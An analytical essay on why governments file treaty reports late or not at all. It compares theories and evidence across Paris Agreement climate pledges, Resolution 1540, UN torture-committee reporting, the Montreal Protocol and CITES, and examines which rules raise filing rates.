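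The UN's voluntary register of conventional arms became harder to interpret when states stopped filing nil returns. More than 120 governments reported at its peak in the early 2000s, many of them with no major weapons trade to declare. By the mid-2010s, fewer than half as many did. Large exporters mostly kept reporting, so the register lost less information about actual sales than those totals suggest. But readers could no longer tell whether a country that filed no report had bought nothing or had bought weapons without disclosing them.

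### Is a thin report better than none?

Defenders of thin reports argue that even a short letter names someone to contact and starts a conversation. This argument has some merit. In 2005 the 1540 Committee replied to the first reports with questions, and some governments answered. Ghana's reviewers worked with its officials to identify capacity-building needs. The Commonwealth Secretariat says reporting also has a domestic benefit, because ministries have to share data to write a report and can see where their policies are failing.

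But most of those benefits depend on work that a truly pro forma report avoids. Ministries don't need to share data if one official copies last year's text. A government can name a contact person in a letter without filing a report at all, as dozens did for the 1540 Committee in 2024. A conversation requires follow-up to the first report, but by 2025 the 1540 Committee was receiving hardly any, so many states seem to have stopped after reporting once.

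A thin first report is therefore worth having, mainly because it gives the reviewing body something to ask about, but a thin fifth report is worth much less unless it truthfully records that nothing has changed.

Counting submissions may reward empty ones. A government that only wants to get off the list of missing parties can file whichever valid document takes the least effort. The compliance committee creates this incentive for NDCs because it closes a case as soon as a pledge arrives, whatever the pledge contains.

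So far, though, few governments seem to have acted on it. Reissuing the old target would have been an easy way to meet the February 2025 deadline, and the committee's test is loose enough that it might well have passed. Only 18 parties filed on time, and most of the others took months to produce pledges with more detail than their previous ones. They evidently thought a late pledge with new content was better, or at least less embarrassing, than a copy of the old one filed on time.

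The committee's handling of BTRs shows how a count of submissions can exclude the emptiest filings. The committee checks separately for the emissions inventory and the information on progress towards the NDC, and it keeps a party on the missing list until it has submitted both. A government could still get off the list by submitting poor data.

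## Why states file late: competing theories and the reasons states give

The usual reasons for breaking a treaty don't explain late or missing filings, because a duty to file does not by itself force a government to close a coal plant or release a prisoner. More than nine in ten parties to the Paris Agreement missed the February 2025 deadline for climate pledges, even though each government decides what its pledge contains and could have met the deadline by promising very little. A one-paragraph letter would satisfy the request in Resolution 1540, but eight states have not sent one in over twenty years.

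### Five explanations

The most charitable explanation is that late states are unable to file. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They blamed most failures on vague treaty language, states' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take. A foreign ministry may sign a treaty in good faith and then find that nobody in the environment ministry can compile an emissions inventory. Punishing such a state achieves little, so Chayes and Chayes preferred clearer rules and technical help.

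Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) disagreed. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, they argued that compliance is high mostly because treaties ask for little beyond what governments would have done anyway. When a treaty asks for more, governments are tempted to cheat, and the expected punishment has to outweigh the gain. Applied to deadlines, this means that a government will put off filing whenever:

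gain from waiting > chance of a reaction × cost of that reaction

Under the Paris Agreement the penalty for filing late is close to zero, so even a small gain from delay is enough, such as avoiding a cabinet quarrel. But this account also predicts that most governments will file on time without any threat, because sending a document demands little. For the first BTRs, 60% of the bound parties did, compared with 9% for the new NDCs, which require a harder decision.

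States gain more from waiting if something useful might happen in the meantime, such as a rival revealing its target, an election changing the government, or rich countries offering more money. *NDCs*, an analysis by the climate think tank E3G, argues similarly that the EU's repeated postponements contributed to a cascade of delays in China, India and other large economies.

Overload differs from weak capacity because even a competent ministry can have too many reports to write. In a report to the UN on the human rights treaties, Alston (1997) concluded that the review system could function only because so many states reported late or not at all. He suggested merging reports or limiting each country's report to the issues that mattered most there.

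Charlesworth and Larking (2014), in *Human Rights and the Universal Periodic Review*, focused more on governments that do take part. They distinguished rituals, which can build a shared commitment, from ritualism, in which a government follows the agreed procedure but ignores its purpose. A ritualist government should file on time, since that is the easy part of the procedure. Ritualism therefore explains empty documents and near-perfect attendance better than it explains late filing.

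| Explanation | Who should be late | When | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak capacity and unclear rules | Poor, small or war-torn states | For years, especially with technical reports | Staff, money, data and plainer rules |
| No cost for failure | Any state with something to gain from delay | Whenever nobody reacts | Penalties or publicity |
| Strategic waiting | Large emitters, governments facing elections, states seeking finance | Until the rival files, the election passes or the money arrives | A date on which all the main rivals file together |
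| Overload | States with many duties and few officials | When several deadlines fall close together | Fewer, merged or better spaced reports |
| Empty ritual | Very few, as long as others are watching | When nobody reads the report | Harder questions about content |

The deadlines of 2024 and 2025 provide a rough test of whether overload makes states late, because the first BTRs were due only 41 days before the new NDCs. The least developed countries and small island states could skip the BTR, so they should have had more time for their pledges. *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (Dunne, 2025) lists 13 parties that submitted on time. They include three of the 75 exempt states (4%), the Marshall Islands, Saint Lucia and Singapore, and 10 of the other 120 (8%). The exempt states were therefore not more punctual, but they are also poorer on average, which may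 have cancelled out the benefit of a lighter workload.

### The reasons parties gave

In April 2025 the Paris compliance committee notified the parties with missing documents and asked them to explain. By October it had enough answers to group the reasons under four headings, which the UNFCCC published.

Parties that cited finance said the money was too little, too late or too uncertain. Some also complained that the institutions meant to help them prepare their documents had been slow, had not responded or had changed their rules. Technical problems included gaps in emissions data, a shortage of people who could build models, and the lack of a working inventory system. Institutional problems included poor coordination between ministries, changes of government, staff turnover and trouble hiring consultants. The last group of reasons was political instability, armed conflict, occupation and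 genocide.

The committee did not publish how many parties gave each reason, so a reason given by one government looks the same as one given by fifty. According to the UNFCCC, lengthy approval processes and the time needed for public consultation were not on the list in July but appeared in October, after replies on behalf of 63 more parties. Those reasons would fit the EU, which had not yet filed, and a single letter for the EU and its member states would account for 28 of the 63.

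The reasons on the list fit Chayes and Chayes well. No government appears to have told the committee that it was waiting for a rival to file or holding out for a better offer, or that it saw no harm in being late.

### Who answered, and what silence means

By mid-July 2025, 23 of the 171 parties with overdue pledges (13%) had replied to the committee. If every later reply came from a party that had not written before, 103 parties (60%) had explained their late pledges by July 2026. That is the maximum, so at least 68 had given the committee no reason.

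The parties that replied were also unusually slow. Many governments filed without ever answering the letters, so the committee heard mainly from those still far from finishing. Their problems may have been worse than those of a government that filed five months late.

A government that doesn't write to say its pledge will be late may be about to file, may have nobody to open the mail because of a civil war, or may not care. Its silence doesn't show which. According to the UNFCCC, twelve parties had still not sent such a letter by July 2026. A lack of technical expertise may explain their missing documents, but it doesn't explain why they didn't answer the letters, since a reply requires no emissions model or foreign consultant.

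The four parties that spoke to the committee in October 2025 gave mixed evidence on whether a lack of money was the obstacle. Some had received support and others said the support was not enough, but all four confirmed dates for finishing their documents. Nine months later the committee was still following up with three of them.

### The European Union and other rich latecomers

According to Dunne, EU officials said in February 2025 that the bloc's slow procedure for passing new laws made the deadline "basically impossible" to meet. That was probably true by then, but the EU had known about the nine-to-twelve-month rule since 2015 and chose to settle its 2035 pledge together with a new legal target for 2040. By contrast, it filed its first pledge in March 2015 on the basis of a political agreement between national leaders, and passed much of the legislation three years later.

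The EU's 2035 target was simple to calculate. In September 2025 EU ministers announced a provisional range of 66.25–72.5% below 1990 levels, and in November the EU formally filed the same range. The lower figure is the 2035 point on a straight line from the EU's 55% target for 2030 to net zero in 2050. The upper figure is the midpoint between 55% in 2030 and 90% in 2040. The delay came from bargaining between governments over the 2040 target. That is a real institutional constraint, but the governments created it themselves, and more staff would hardly have helped.

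Elections are another common explanation. The EU elected a new parliament in June 2024 and had to wait until December for a new Commission. The UK changed government that July and still filed on time. Australia signalled that it would wait until after its May 2025 election, partly because it was unsure what the American election would mean. It pledged in September, four months after the vote, so the election can't explain the whole delay.

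None of the Nordic countries met the deadline either, according to UNRIC's *None of the Nordic countries submitted climate plans before deadline*. This reflects less on Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which file through the EU, but Norway and Iceland write their own pledges and have capable ministries. The countries that missed the deadline produced nearly 80% of the world's economic output, so they had most of the money and expertise.

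E3G is probably right that the EU's delay made it easier for others to delay, but the timing supports only part of the claim. China announced its target in September, before EU governments had agreed on theirs, and the two filed within days of each other. Each may have been waiting for the other, or both may have been working towards COP30. E3G also argues that the UN's informal extension to September reduced the pressure on large emitters. That may have been true in the spring, when hardly anyone filed, but the new date then drew far more pledges than the legal deadline had.

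### India was in no hurry

Unnamed Indian officials told the Indian Express in early 2025 that they were in "no hurry" to file India's climate pledge and might do so in the second half of the year. They said the pledge would reflect India's disappointment with the climate finance agreed at COP29, where developed countries had offered $300 billion a year by 2035 and poorer countries had wanted more than $1 trillion. At COP30 in November, India's environment minister promised the pledge by the end of December. The government had not explained the delay, according to the BBC's *India's delayed action plan raises eyebrows at COP30 climate summit*.

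India missed that date too. Its cabinet approved the pledge on 25 March 2026 and the UN published it on 24 April, more than fourteen months after the deadline.

Weak capacity is an unconvincing explanation here. India sent the UN a technical report on its emissions on 30 December 2024, six weeks before the pledge was due. Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Q&A*, shows that the new targets were also modest. India promised to reduce emissions per unit of economic output by 47% from 2005 levels by 2035, up from its existing target of 45% by 2030. It also promised that non-fossil sources would make up 60% of its electricity capacity by 2035. These sources already made up 52.6% in February 2026, and the International Energy Agency expected existing policies to reach 60% by about 2030. These targets do not seem to have needed an extra year of analysis.

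Waiting for finance is a more plausible reason. The parties with money problems on the committee's list lacked funds to write a pledge, while India wanted funds to carry one out. But India did not have to file late to keep its bargaining position. The final document makes its commitments depend on foreign support and allows India to change them if the support falls short, and officials could have included the same terms in February 2025.

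Waiting for rivals also cannot explain the last five months of India's delay, because China and the EU had both filed by then. Chandrasekhar points out that India's pledges have been late before. The previous one, for the 2020 round, came in 2022. The finance dispute gave India a reason to wait, but the delay may have lasted so long mainly because it did India so little harm.

### War, poverty and overdue reports

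Civil war can explain at most some of Sierra Leone's missed reports. In March 2000 the UN listed 13 that the country had missed under the racial discrimination convention alone. Those reports fall due every two years, so the first missed one dates from the mid-1970s. About eight of the 13 were already overdue when the war began in 1991.

Liberia's record is similar. It had missed 12 reports by the same date, about seven of which were due before its civil war started at the end of 1989. The wars must have made it much harder to catch up, but neither country had been reporting in peacetime. Both were poor and faced few consequences for missing deadlines, so weak capacity and the lack of any penalty explain the record about equally well. Both later took part in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), so they could evidently prepare for one scheduled review in front of other governments.

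Papua New Guinea shows how uneven capacity can be within one government. In February 2026, a year after its NDC was due, it was holding a second national consultation on the draft. *ESCAP backs PNG climate plans at NDC 3.0 consultation* (Isimeli, 2026) reports that a UN official at the event praised the country for completing its first BTR, which it could have skipped as a small island state. It had therefore finished an optional technical report while its compulsory pledge was overdue. Its officials were clearly able to prepare UN reports, and the consultation probably explains at least part of the delay. Some parties told the committee that consultations had delayed their own pledges.

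### Requests for help

Asking for help takes some effort, so a request should be better evidence of weak capacity than a complaint. By August 2025, eleven states had asked the 1540 Committee for direct help, mainly with submitting national reports or voluntary action plans. Only eight states have never reported, so at least three of the eleven had already filed a report. Some states therefore still have difficulty with paperwork after they first file.

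The committee also had 33 requests from 24 states to be matched with a donor. These are weaker evidence about why states report late, because a state may want port scanners or help drafting a law rather than help with reporting.

Eleven is a small number for a resolution addressed to 193 countries, but the need is probably greater. An office with one overworked official may not find time to write a request, and may not expect much from it. When the committee invited all UN members and 39 organisations to update their offers of help, two states and one organisation did so. The committee received four matching requests in 2024 and none in the first seven months of 2025.

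Help does not always produce a report either, as the committee's experts found in Mali.

### Why governments plead incapacity

A government that tells the Paris committee it lacks staff may get sympathy, more time or an introduction to a climate fund. A government that says it is withholding its pledge to put pressure on donors admits to a deliberate breach and reveals its tactics. The first government therefore has much more reason to write to the committee, even if both would be telling the truth. A government that is delaying on purpose can also usually cite a real shortage, since few environment ministries have all the staff they want.

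This makes a government's claim that it lacks capacity weak evidence. Suppose that 100 governments are late, half because they lack capacity and half by choice. All of the first group blame a lack of capacity, and so do 80% of the second. Of the 90 governments that make this claim, 50 are telling the truth, so the claim raises the chance that a government lacks capacity from 50% to only 56%. The percentages are invented, but the claim will be weak evidence whenever most governments that file late by choice also make it.

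Specific complaints deserve more weight because the committee can check them. If a government says that a particular fund has not answered its application, the committee can ask the fund. An admission that hurts the speaker is also more credible than an excuse, which makes the Indian officials' remark useful. But they were speaking anonymously to a newspaper at home, where impatience with rich countries is popular, so they may have exaggerated how relaxed they were.

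Governments' actions are often better evidence of why they file late than the reasons they give. A government can't build a missing inventory system in the week before a summit, so one that files just in time was probably waiting for a decision, though a summit can also push officials to finish work they had neglected. Several governments missed dates they had set themselves, which suggests poor planning or low priority more than a clever strategy.

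### Rich and poor late filers

Domestic bargaining and strategic waiting together best explain why rich countries file late. The EU and Australia had the staff and data they needed, and they filed when their politicians had agreed on a number and a summit was close. The lack of a penalty allowed them to delay, but it can't explain when they filed, because it was the same in June as in November. There was also no penalty for submitting biennial transparency reports late, yet most parties bound to submit them did so on time. Ritualism explains very little here. A ritualist government would have filed its old target again in February, and the United States has refused even to attend its Universal Periodic Review.

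Among poor countries, weak capacity is a better explanation, especially for reports that need data. Overload probably makes the problem worse, but the two are hard to separate in a ministry where the same few people write everything. Neither fully explains the pattern. By July 2026, 28 of the 75 least developed and small island states had filed a BTR that they were free to skip, and the Marshall Islands and Saint Lucia, small island states with far fewer officials than the EU, had filed their pledges on time. Sierra Leone also missed reports before its war, which suggests that poor governments, like rich ones, give little priority to deadlines that nobody enforces.

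India belongs with the rich late filers, despite its much lower income per person, because it had officials who could write the pledge and its government chose to wait.

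## Who files, and whether filing changes conduct: statistical studies

A government's excuse for a late report is weak evidence of the real cause, but researchers can look for what reporting states have in common. The fullest data come from the UN Convention against Torture, which requires a first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2015) found that the reporting records of a state's neighbours helped to predict whether it reported to the Committee against Torture, but its income did not.

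### The first 24 years of torture reports

Between 1988 and January 2012, states owed the committee 506 reports and sent 313. The committee accepted combined reports or partial information in place of another 23, which left 170 missing. Only 19 reports, under 4% of those due, arrived by their deadline. Another 107 were up to a year late, and 65 were more than five years late. Even excluding the missing reports, the median delay was therefore between one and five years.

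Sweden sent the first report two days early, and 11 of the 15 states with reports due in 1988 filed that year. But average delays then grew. European states had the best record, and states in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa had the worst.

### What predicted a report

Creamer and Simmons used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds that a report arrives (the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't) while holding the others constant. They had full data on 364 reports, including some that never arrived. The last column below converts their estimates from odds to probabilities for a report that would otherwise have a 64% chance of arriving, the average in their wider data.

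| Characteristic of the state | Change in the odds | New chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Has a national human rights institution | about three times higher | 84% |
| Lets individuals complain to the committee | about four times higher | 88% |
| Region's reporting rate is 10 points higher | about 80% higher | 76% |
| Is a democracy with an undemocratic past | about 60% lower | 41% |
| Income, level of democracy, torture record, number of treaties joined | no clear change | – |

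A national human rights institution, an independent public body that promotes and monitors rights, may help officials write the report or press them to send it. But governments that create one may already care more about human rights. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that they cannot easily separate these explanations.

They interpret the regional result as imitation, in which a government sees its neighbours fail to report and concludes that it can do the same. They therefore suggest that the UN work with groups of neighbouring countries instead of individual ones. Imitation is plausible, but neighbours have other things in common. Many European governments, for example, also answer to a regional anti-torture committee, so they may already have much of the material they need, whether or not their neighbours report.

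The article also contrasts this regional effect with that of the worldwide reporting rate, which seemed to have no influence. This contrast is unreliable because the worldwide rate is the same for every country in a given year, and the model already adjusts for each year separately, which leaves almost no variation from which to estimate the rate's effect. The estimate was −0.3, with a standard error of 34.

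The result for new democracies also needs care, because the researchers called a democracy "newly transitioned" if it had ever fallen below their threshold since the Second World War or independence. A country that became democratic in the 1970s would still count in 2010. They also tested for a move towards democracy within the past two years. Such a move lowered the odds by more than 80%, but few states in the data had made one.

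Part of that drop may arise because they recorded most country characteristics around the year a report arrived, or around the year it was due if it never did. Suppose a dictatorship fell in 1999, a report was due in 2000, and the new government sent it in 2006. The data would show an established government reporting, whereas if the report had never come, they would show a government just out of a transition failing to report. So some of the new democracies' apparent reluctance may be delay. This is consistent with Creamer and Simmons's view that such governments wait until they are ready for the political consequences of being candid.

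The same choice means the regression can't measure punctuality, because a report ten years late counts as submitted. The article's conclusion nevertheless links human rights institutions with on-time reporting. The model also omits a state's own past lateness, so it doesn't show whether missing one deadline makes a state more likely to miss the next.

### Does money matter?

The finding on income doesn't hold across the human rights treaties more broadly, where richer states are more likely to report. States that have joined many of these treaties are also more likely to report, but in the torture data the number of treaties a state had joined made no clear difference. Creamer and Simmons thought overload, or reporting fatigue, might explain the torture result.

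The findings on income could be consistent if money helps mainly by paying for competent administration. LeBlanc, Huibregtse and Meister (2010) found a strong link between effective government and reporting under four treaties, including the torture convention. A poor state with a small but capable office could then report better than a rich state with a weak administration. Torture reports may also depend less on money than most, because an honest report embarrasses the state no matter how many officials it has to write it.

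A cruder comparison is possible for Resolution 1540. Six of the roughly 44 least developed countries (about one in seven) have never filed a first report, compared with two of the roughly 149 other UN members (about one in 75). Poverty therefore seems to make filing less likely. But several of the six have also been at war, and Mali borders two of the others, Guinea and Mauritania, so war or a regional effect could also explain the pattern. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations.

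### Ranking climate reporters

Weikmans and Gupta built indices of how far countries follow the UNFCCC's climate reporting rules, both in how often they report and in how much of the required information they include. The indices, first published in 2021, cover the biennial reports that preceded the Paris Agreement's biennial transparency reports. Compliance varied widely between countries and showed no clear general improvement after 2014.

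FIIA's *Transparency in multilateral climate governance* explains that the scores come from the UN's own reviews. They cover only mandatory requirements, so a developing country gets no credit for volunteering information that the rules merely encourage. It may also lose marks because its reviewers were strict. Weikmans and Gupta themselves question what differences in the scores mean, given how the reviewers assess reports.

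The rankings alone do not show whether income, democracy or neighbours' behaviour matters for climate reports, and the researchers called for further work to explain the pattern. The project planned to adapt its method to the Paris rules, according to its website, the *Climate Transparency Adherence Index*. Comparing the old and new scores would show whether countries that reported poorly before 2024 still do, which would directly test whether bad reporting is a habit.

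### Scoring candour

To judge what states actually told the torture committee, Creamer and Simmons scored all 313 reports.

| Part of the score | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and policies | 0–2 | Admitting gaps systematically and describing steps to close them |
| Practice | 0–3 | Admitting failures systematically and outlining remedies |
| Data | 0–1 | At least one set of relevant statistics |
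| Response to the committee | 0–3 | Outlining action on most of its earlier concerns |

The first three parts make up a quality score, which averaged 3.3 out of six. Responsiveness is scored separately and averaged 1.6 out of three. It is scored only for later reports, because a state filing for the first time has no earlier recommendations to answer.

The scale gives higher scores to more self-critical reports but does not test their accuracy. A government could gain points by admitting that prisoners get too little food while leaving out that guards beat them. A country with few problems has less to admit, so the coders also considered how thoroughly each report discussed the country's shortcomings.

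Democracies were no more likely to send a report, but the reports they sent were more candid. Democracies with an undemocratic past sent fewer reports but scored even higher on quality and responsiveness. One possible explanation is that a new government is happy to document its predecessor's abuses. Another is that new democracies with something to hide stayed silent, so only the candid ones entered the data. The estimated effect on responsiveness, about five standard deviations on the model's underlying scale, is hard to believe. It rests on 180 reports and a model with separate adjustments for every country and year, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

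States with human rights institutions scored about a point higher on quality, but that gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. The link between having an institution and responsiveness remained. Income made no clear difference to either score.

Reports also seemed to improve with practice. In the article's chart, scores rise with report number, partly because first reports were marked out of six and later ones out of nine. The better evidence of improvement is that first reports, all marked on the same scale, became more candid over time. Much of that improvement came before the UN issued common reporting guidelines in 2004, so the guidelines can't explain all of it.

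### Repeated reviews and later abuse

Creamer and Simmons asked in a second article, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), whether states treat people better after reporting. They followed 154 parties to the torture convention from 1988 to 2014. They measured conduct with human rights protection scores by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, which cover killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention as well as torture. On this scale, zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation.

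This question is hard to answer with an ordinary regression because reviews and conduct can affect each other over time. Suppose a first review leads a government to improve its prisons, and the improvement makes it more willing to attend a second review. If researchers hold prison conditions constant, they leave part of the first review's benefit out of their estimate, but if they don't, they may credit the second review with an improvement that came before it.

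Creamer and Simmons dealt with this by weighting. They first estimated each state's chance of going through a review in each year, using its wealth, institutions, past conduct and history with the committee, among other things. They then gave more weight to states that had done something unlikely. Suppose ten similar states each have a 20% chance of a review, and two go through one. Each of the two counts five times, and each of the other eight counts 1.25 times. Both groups now stand for ten states with the same characteristics, so a comparison between them is fairer. (The article uses a scaled version of these weights.)

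They measured conduct two years after each review:

- The effect of a single review was 0.150, barely distinguishable from zero. In some versions of the model it was not distinguishable at all.
- Each additional review in a state's history raised its score by 0.235, a result that was statistically significant at the 1% level.

For comparison, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 in the year after the Orange Revolution, and Argentina's rose by 0.267 in a year when a new president was purging the police and military leadership. The estimated effect of an average review is larger than Ukraine's rise, so it is not obviously modest, although Creamer and Simmons call it modest and think its small size makes it more believable. If the effects simply add up, four extra reviews would raise a score by 0.94, nearly a full standard deviation. That seems a lot for a few meetings, which is a reason to suspect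 that some of the difference has another cause.

The result also concerns reviews, so a report still awaiting review by a committee would not count. Creamer and Simmons stress that reporting alone does not produce the same results as repeated exchanges with the committee.

### From Geneva to the national parliament

In the proposed sequence, a state reports facts, the committee responds with recommendations, and journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians can then quote them. The facts in Argentina's 2002 report, for instance, included disciplinary investigations listed by province and outcome. Creamer and Simmons looked for signs of each step.

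Between 2007 and 2014 the committee typically received more than five alternative accounts from campaign groups, known as shadow reports, for each state report. In all but two of those years, domestic groups submitted more of them than international groups did. Local groups wrote little about countries with minimal torture, and they were also reluctant to write about governments that tortured systematically, presumably because it was dangerous. The committee therefore had less local information about the countries with the worst abuse.

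The researchers also searched leading newspapers in 15 Latin American countries and found that coverage of the committee's work jumped in the year of a review. Venezuelan papers had published almost nothing about the committee until a 2014 review prompted 25 articles. There was much less coverage in Brazil, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru, which had gone through fewer reviews.

The legislative evidence comes from debates in Chile, Argentina and Mexico. In May 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. The president proposed a bill that September, citing the recommendation, but it stalled. Ten deputies introduced another in 2014, which became law in November 2016 after senators removed a clause that would have ruled out amnesties for torture and time limits on prosecuting it. Argentina took eight years to create the prevention body that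 the committee had recommended in 2004, and acted only after a UN subcommittee visited. Mexico passed a new torture law in 2017, four and a half years after the committee criticised the old one.

These cases are good evidence that politicians use the recommendations. They fit the statistical result less well, because the model measures conduct two years after a review and all three laws took more than twice that long, too late to explain an improvement by then. Publicity or police training might work faster, and laws prompted by earlier reviews could be taking effect by the time of a later one, but the article does not measure how much each contributed. Creamer and Simmons also chose Latin America because its active campaign groups and fairly free press made this route to change plausible. The same review might go unnoticed in a country without them.

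Reporting may also change conduct in ways that depend less on publicity. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, add that officials may absorb international norms, learn from the exchange and build their own capacity, and that reviews may help the law develop. Officials could learn this way even where newspapers are censored, though a government that wants to torture people would presumably disregard what they learned.

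### Similar findings in women's rights and labour

In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018), Creamer and Simmons found that reporting to the women's rights committee also had a significant positive effect on women's rights. They again found signs of its influence among campaign groups, in newspapers and in parliaments. This supports the torture results with evidence from another treaty, but the same researchers used much the same approach, so any bias in it could affect both results.

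Labour rights have a longer history of reporting. Creamer and Simmons describe the International Labour Organization's record of self-reporting as one of the most robust, which they attribute to its stronger supervision. Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021), in *Compliance without Coercion*, found that governments' respect for labour rights improved after the organisation published reports on violations. Because the organisation wrote those reports, the result is better evidence for the effect of outside scrutiny than for the effect of governments' own filings.

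### Would the same states have improved anyway?

Climate Strategies' *Transparency Adherence Indices* suggests that governments with more ambitious climate policies may be more willing to report. If so, their reports would be a sign of ambition rather than a cause of it.

Creamer and Simmons tried to address the objection with weights that account for wealth, democracy, recent political transitions and acceptance of individual complaints, all of which might reflect a government's intentions. They found that states with good records were no more likely to report than states with bad ones. States that never reported started with better average scores than states that did, but the reporting states later overtook them.

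That is a good answer to the claim that only well-behaved states report, but a weaker one to the claim that the states that report are those already improving. A country with terrible prisons and a determined new justice minister would have a bad record on the day it reported and a better one two years later, whatever the committee said. The researchers could observe elections and treaty commitments, but not how determined a minister was.

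Creamer and Simmons therefore calculated how large a hidden difference between reviewed and unreviewed states would have to be to undermine the result. The result stayed significant at the usual 5% level until the difference reached about 0.1 on the protection scale, and at the looser 10% level it remained significant with a difference of 0.16. The article describes 0.1 as a bit less than a third of the effect, but it is over two fifths of 0.235. Either way the margin is small, since Argentina's score moved by more than twice as much in a single year. A hidden difference of 0.1 would make the evidence much less certain, though it would not prove that reviews have no effect. Creamer and Simmons conclude that unobserved factors are unlikely to disturb their findings greatly, which is more confident than this test justifies.

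Torture is easy to hide, so a country may also appear to get worse when campaigners start documenting it properly. The researchers preferred Fariss's scores because they adjust for changes in monitors' standards over the years. But a year-by-year adjustment can't fully correct for the extra attention a country gets after its own review. If a review exposes abuses that were already happening, the country's score falls and the study understates the benefit of the review. The study could also overstate the benefit, because police may respond to a review by switching to methods that leave no marks.

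The UN's recent budget cuts may allow a better test. Researchers could compare the later conduct of governments whose reviews were postponed in 2026 with that of governments whose reviews went ahead. Most of the first group had presumably filed their reports, so both groups would have been willing to report. Any difference between them would be harder to attribute to good intentions, as long as the committees did not choose which reviews to postpone based on the countries' conduct.

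## Which rules raise filing rates: comparisons across treaties and reforms

The eight states that have never sent a first report under Resolution 1540 have all filed data for every year up to 2024 under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals. Because the governments are the same, poverty, war and bad politics can't fully explain the difference. Some of it must come from the reports themselves and the rules that govern them.

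### Ozone data: paid offices and a date with consequences

Each party to the Montreal Protocol reports how much of each controlled chemical it made, imported and exported in a calendar year. The treaty requires the figures by 30 September of the following year, and the parties encourage one another to send them by 30 June. The counts below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

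| Data for | Filed by 30 June (encouraged) | Filed by 30 September (required) | Filed by 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 130 | 180 of 197 (91%) | 197 |
| 2017 | 133 | 190 of 197 (96%) | 197 |
| 2018 | 127 | 170 of 197 (86%) | 197 |
| 2019 | 109 | 176 of 198 (89%) | 198 |
| 2020 | 117 | 181 of 198 (91%) | 198 |
| 2021 | 118 | 176 of 198 (89%) | 198 |
| 2022 | 109 | 175 of 198 (88%) | 198 |
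| 2023 | 81 | 163 of 198 (82%) | 198 |
| 2024 | 74 | 170 of 198 (86%) | 197 |

Even the lowest of these on-time rates is far above the 60% for the first climate transparency reports. Late data also arrive quickly. Of the 28 parties that missed the September deadline for 2024, 24 filed within the next 31 days.

At their annual meeting, which began three days later, the parties adopted the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8* (2025). It named the four parties that still had not reported (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe) and declared them in non-compliance until their data arrived. All but Armenia had filed by the following August. The Paris compliance committee, by contrast, was still debating whether to name parties that had ignored its letters for over a year.

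The treaty encourages parties to file by one date and requires them to file by another, in September, which allows a comparison within a single treaty. Between the 2017 and 2024 data, the number of parties that filed by the encouraged date fell by 44%, while the number that filed by the required date fell by 11%. Legal force alone probably doesn't explain this, since hardly any parties met the binding deadline for climate pledges. The September deadline differs because a committee and then a meeting of all the parties check soon afterwards which parties have filed.

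The treaty also pays for much of the work. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the parties set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, and the Implementation Committee in 1992 to examine possible breaches. The fund helps pay for a national ozone office in nearly every developing country. An official there knows the importers, runs the licensing system and fills in the same form each year.

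These offices seem to remove the advantage rich countries usually have in filing. By 28 August 2026, a month before the deadline for the 2025 data, 103 of the 147 developing parties (70%) had filed, compared with 33 of the 51 other parties (65%). Developing countries have another reason to file early, because the fund uses the data to decide how to help them.

The effects of the money and the committee are hard to separate because both have existed since the early 1990s and were in place in every year the table covers. The form is also easier than most treaty reports, because parties report only quantities of a limited list of chemicals, many of which pass through customs. But ease can't explain why late parties hurry in October, and a Resolution 1540 report could also have been easy, since it could have been a single paragraph.

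Online filing did not obviously improve on-time reporting. The number of parties using the online system rose from four for 2016 data to 128 for 2024 data, while the on-time rate fell from 91% to 86%. The system may have prevented a bigger fall, since the parties added hydrofluorocarbons, a large group of refrigerants, to the treaty in the meantime. Even so, these figures give little reason to expect a better web form to fix late filing.

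Paid offices address weak capacity, and the public list addresses the lack of consequences for failing to report. The list costs almost nothing. The smallest office grants have recently been about $60,000 a year, so 147 of them would cost about $9 million a year, though many countries receive more. That is a small part of the fund. Donors last replenished it with $965 million for three years, mostly to replace the chemicals. The amount for 2027–2029 was on the agenda for governments' November 2026 meeting, according to IISD, a think tank that covers environmental negotiations.

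### Wildlife reports and the threat of a trade ban

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) has a harsher penalty. Each party must report its wildlife trade by 31 October of the following year. If a party fails to report for three years in a row without a good reason, the convention's Standing Committee can recommend that all other parties stop authorising trade with it in listed species.

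In November 2023 the committee gave eleven parties 60 days to send their missing reports. Eight did so, according to CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2025). The secretariat announced suspensions for the other three on 12 January 2024. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines filed the same day, and Brunei had filed by 27 February. Within four months, ten of the eleven had cleared at least three years of missing reports, and only Somalia remained suspended.

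The secretariat attributes the eight quick responses to its reminders, but these reminders came with a deadline and a threat. The Gambia and Guinea, which were among the eight, have not filed a first report under Resolution 1540 despite years of letters from the 1540 Committee.

CITES also has reports that the three-year suspension rule does not cover, which allows a comparison. Every three years, parties are supposed to complete a questionnaire on how they are implementing the convention. Only 62 of the 184 parties (34%) had filed the current version by November 2023, according to CITES (2025). At that date, the committee had just warned eleven parties about their trade reports, and four others were already suspended. The remaining 169 (92%) had therefore filed at least one of their last three trade reports or had given an acceptable excuse.

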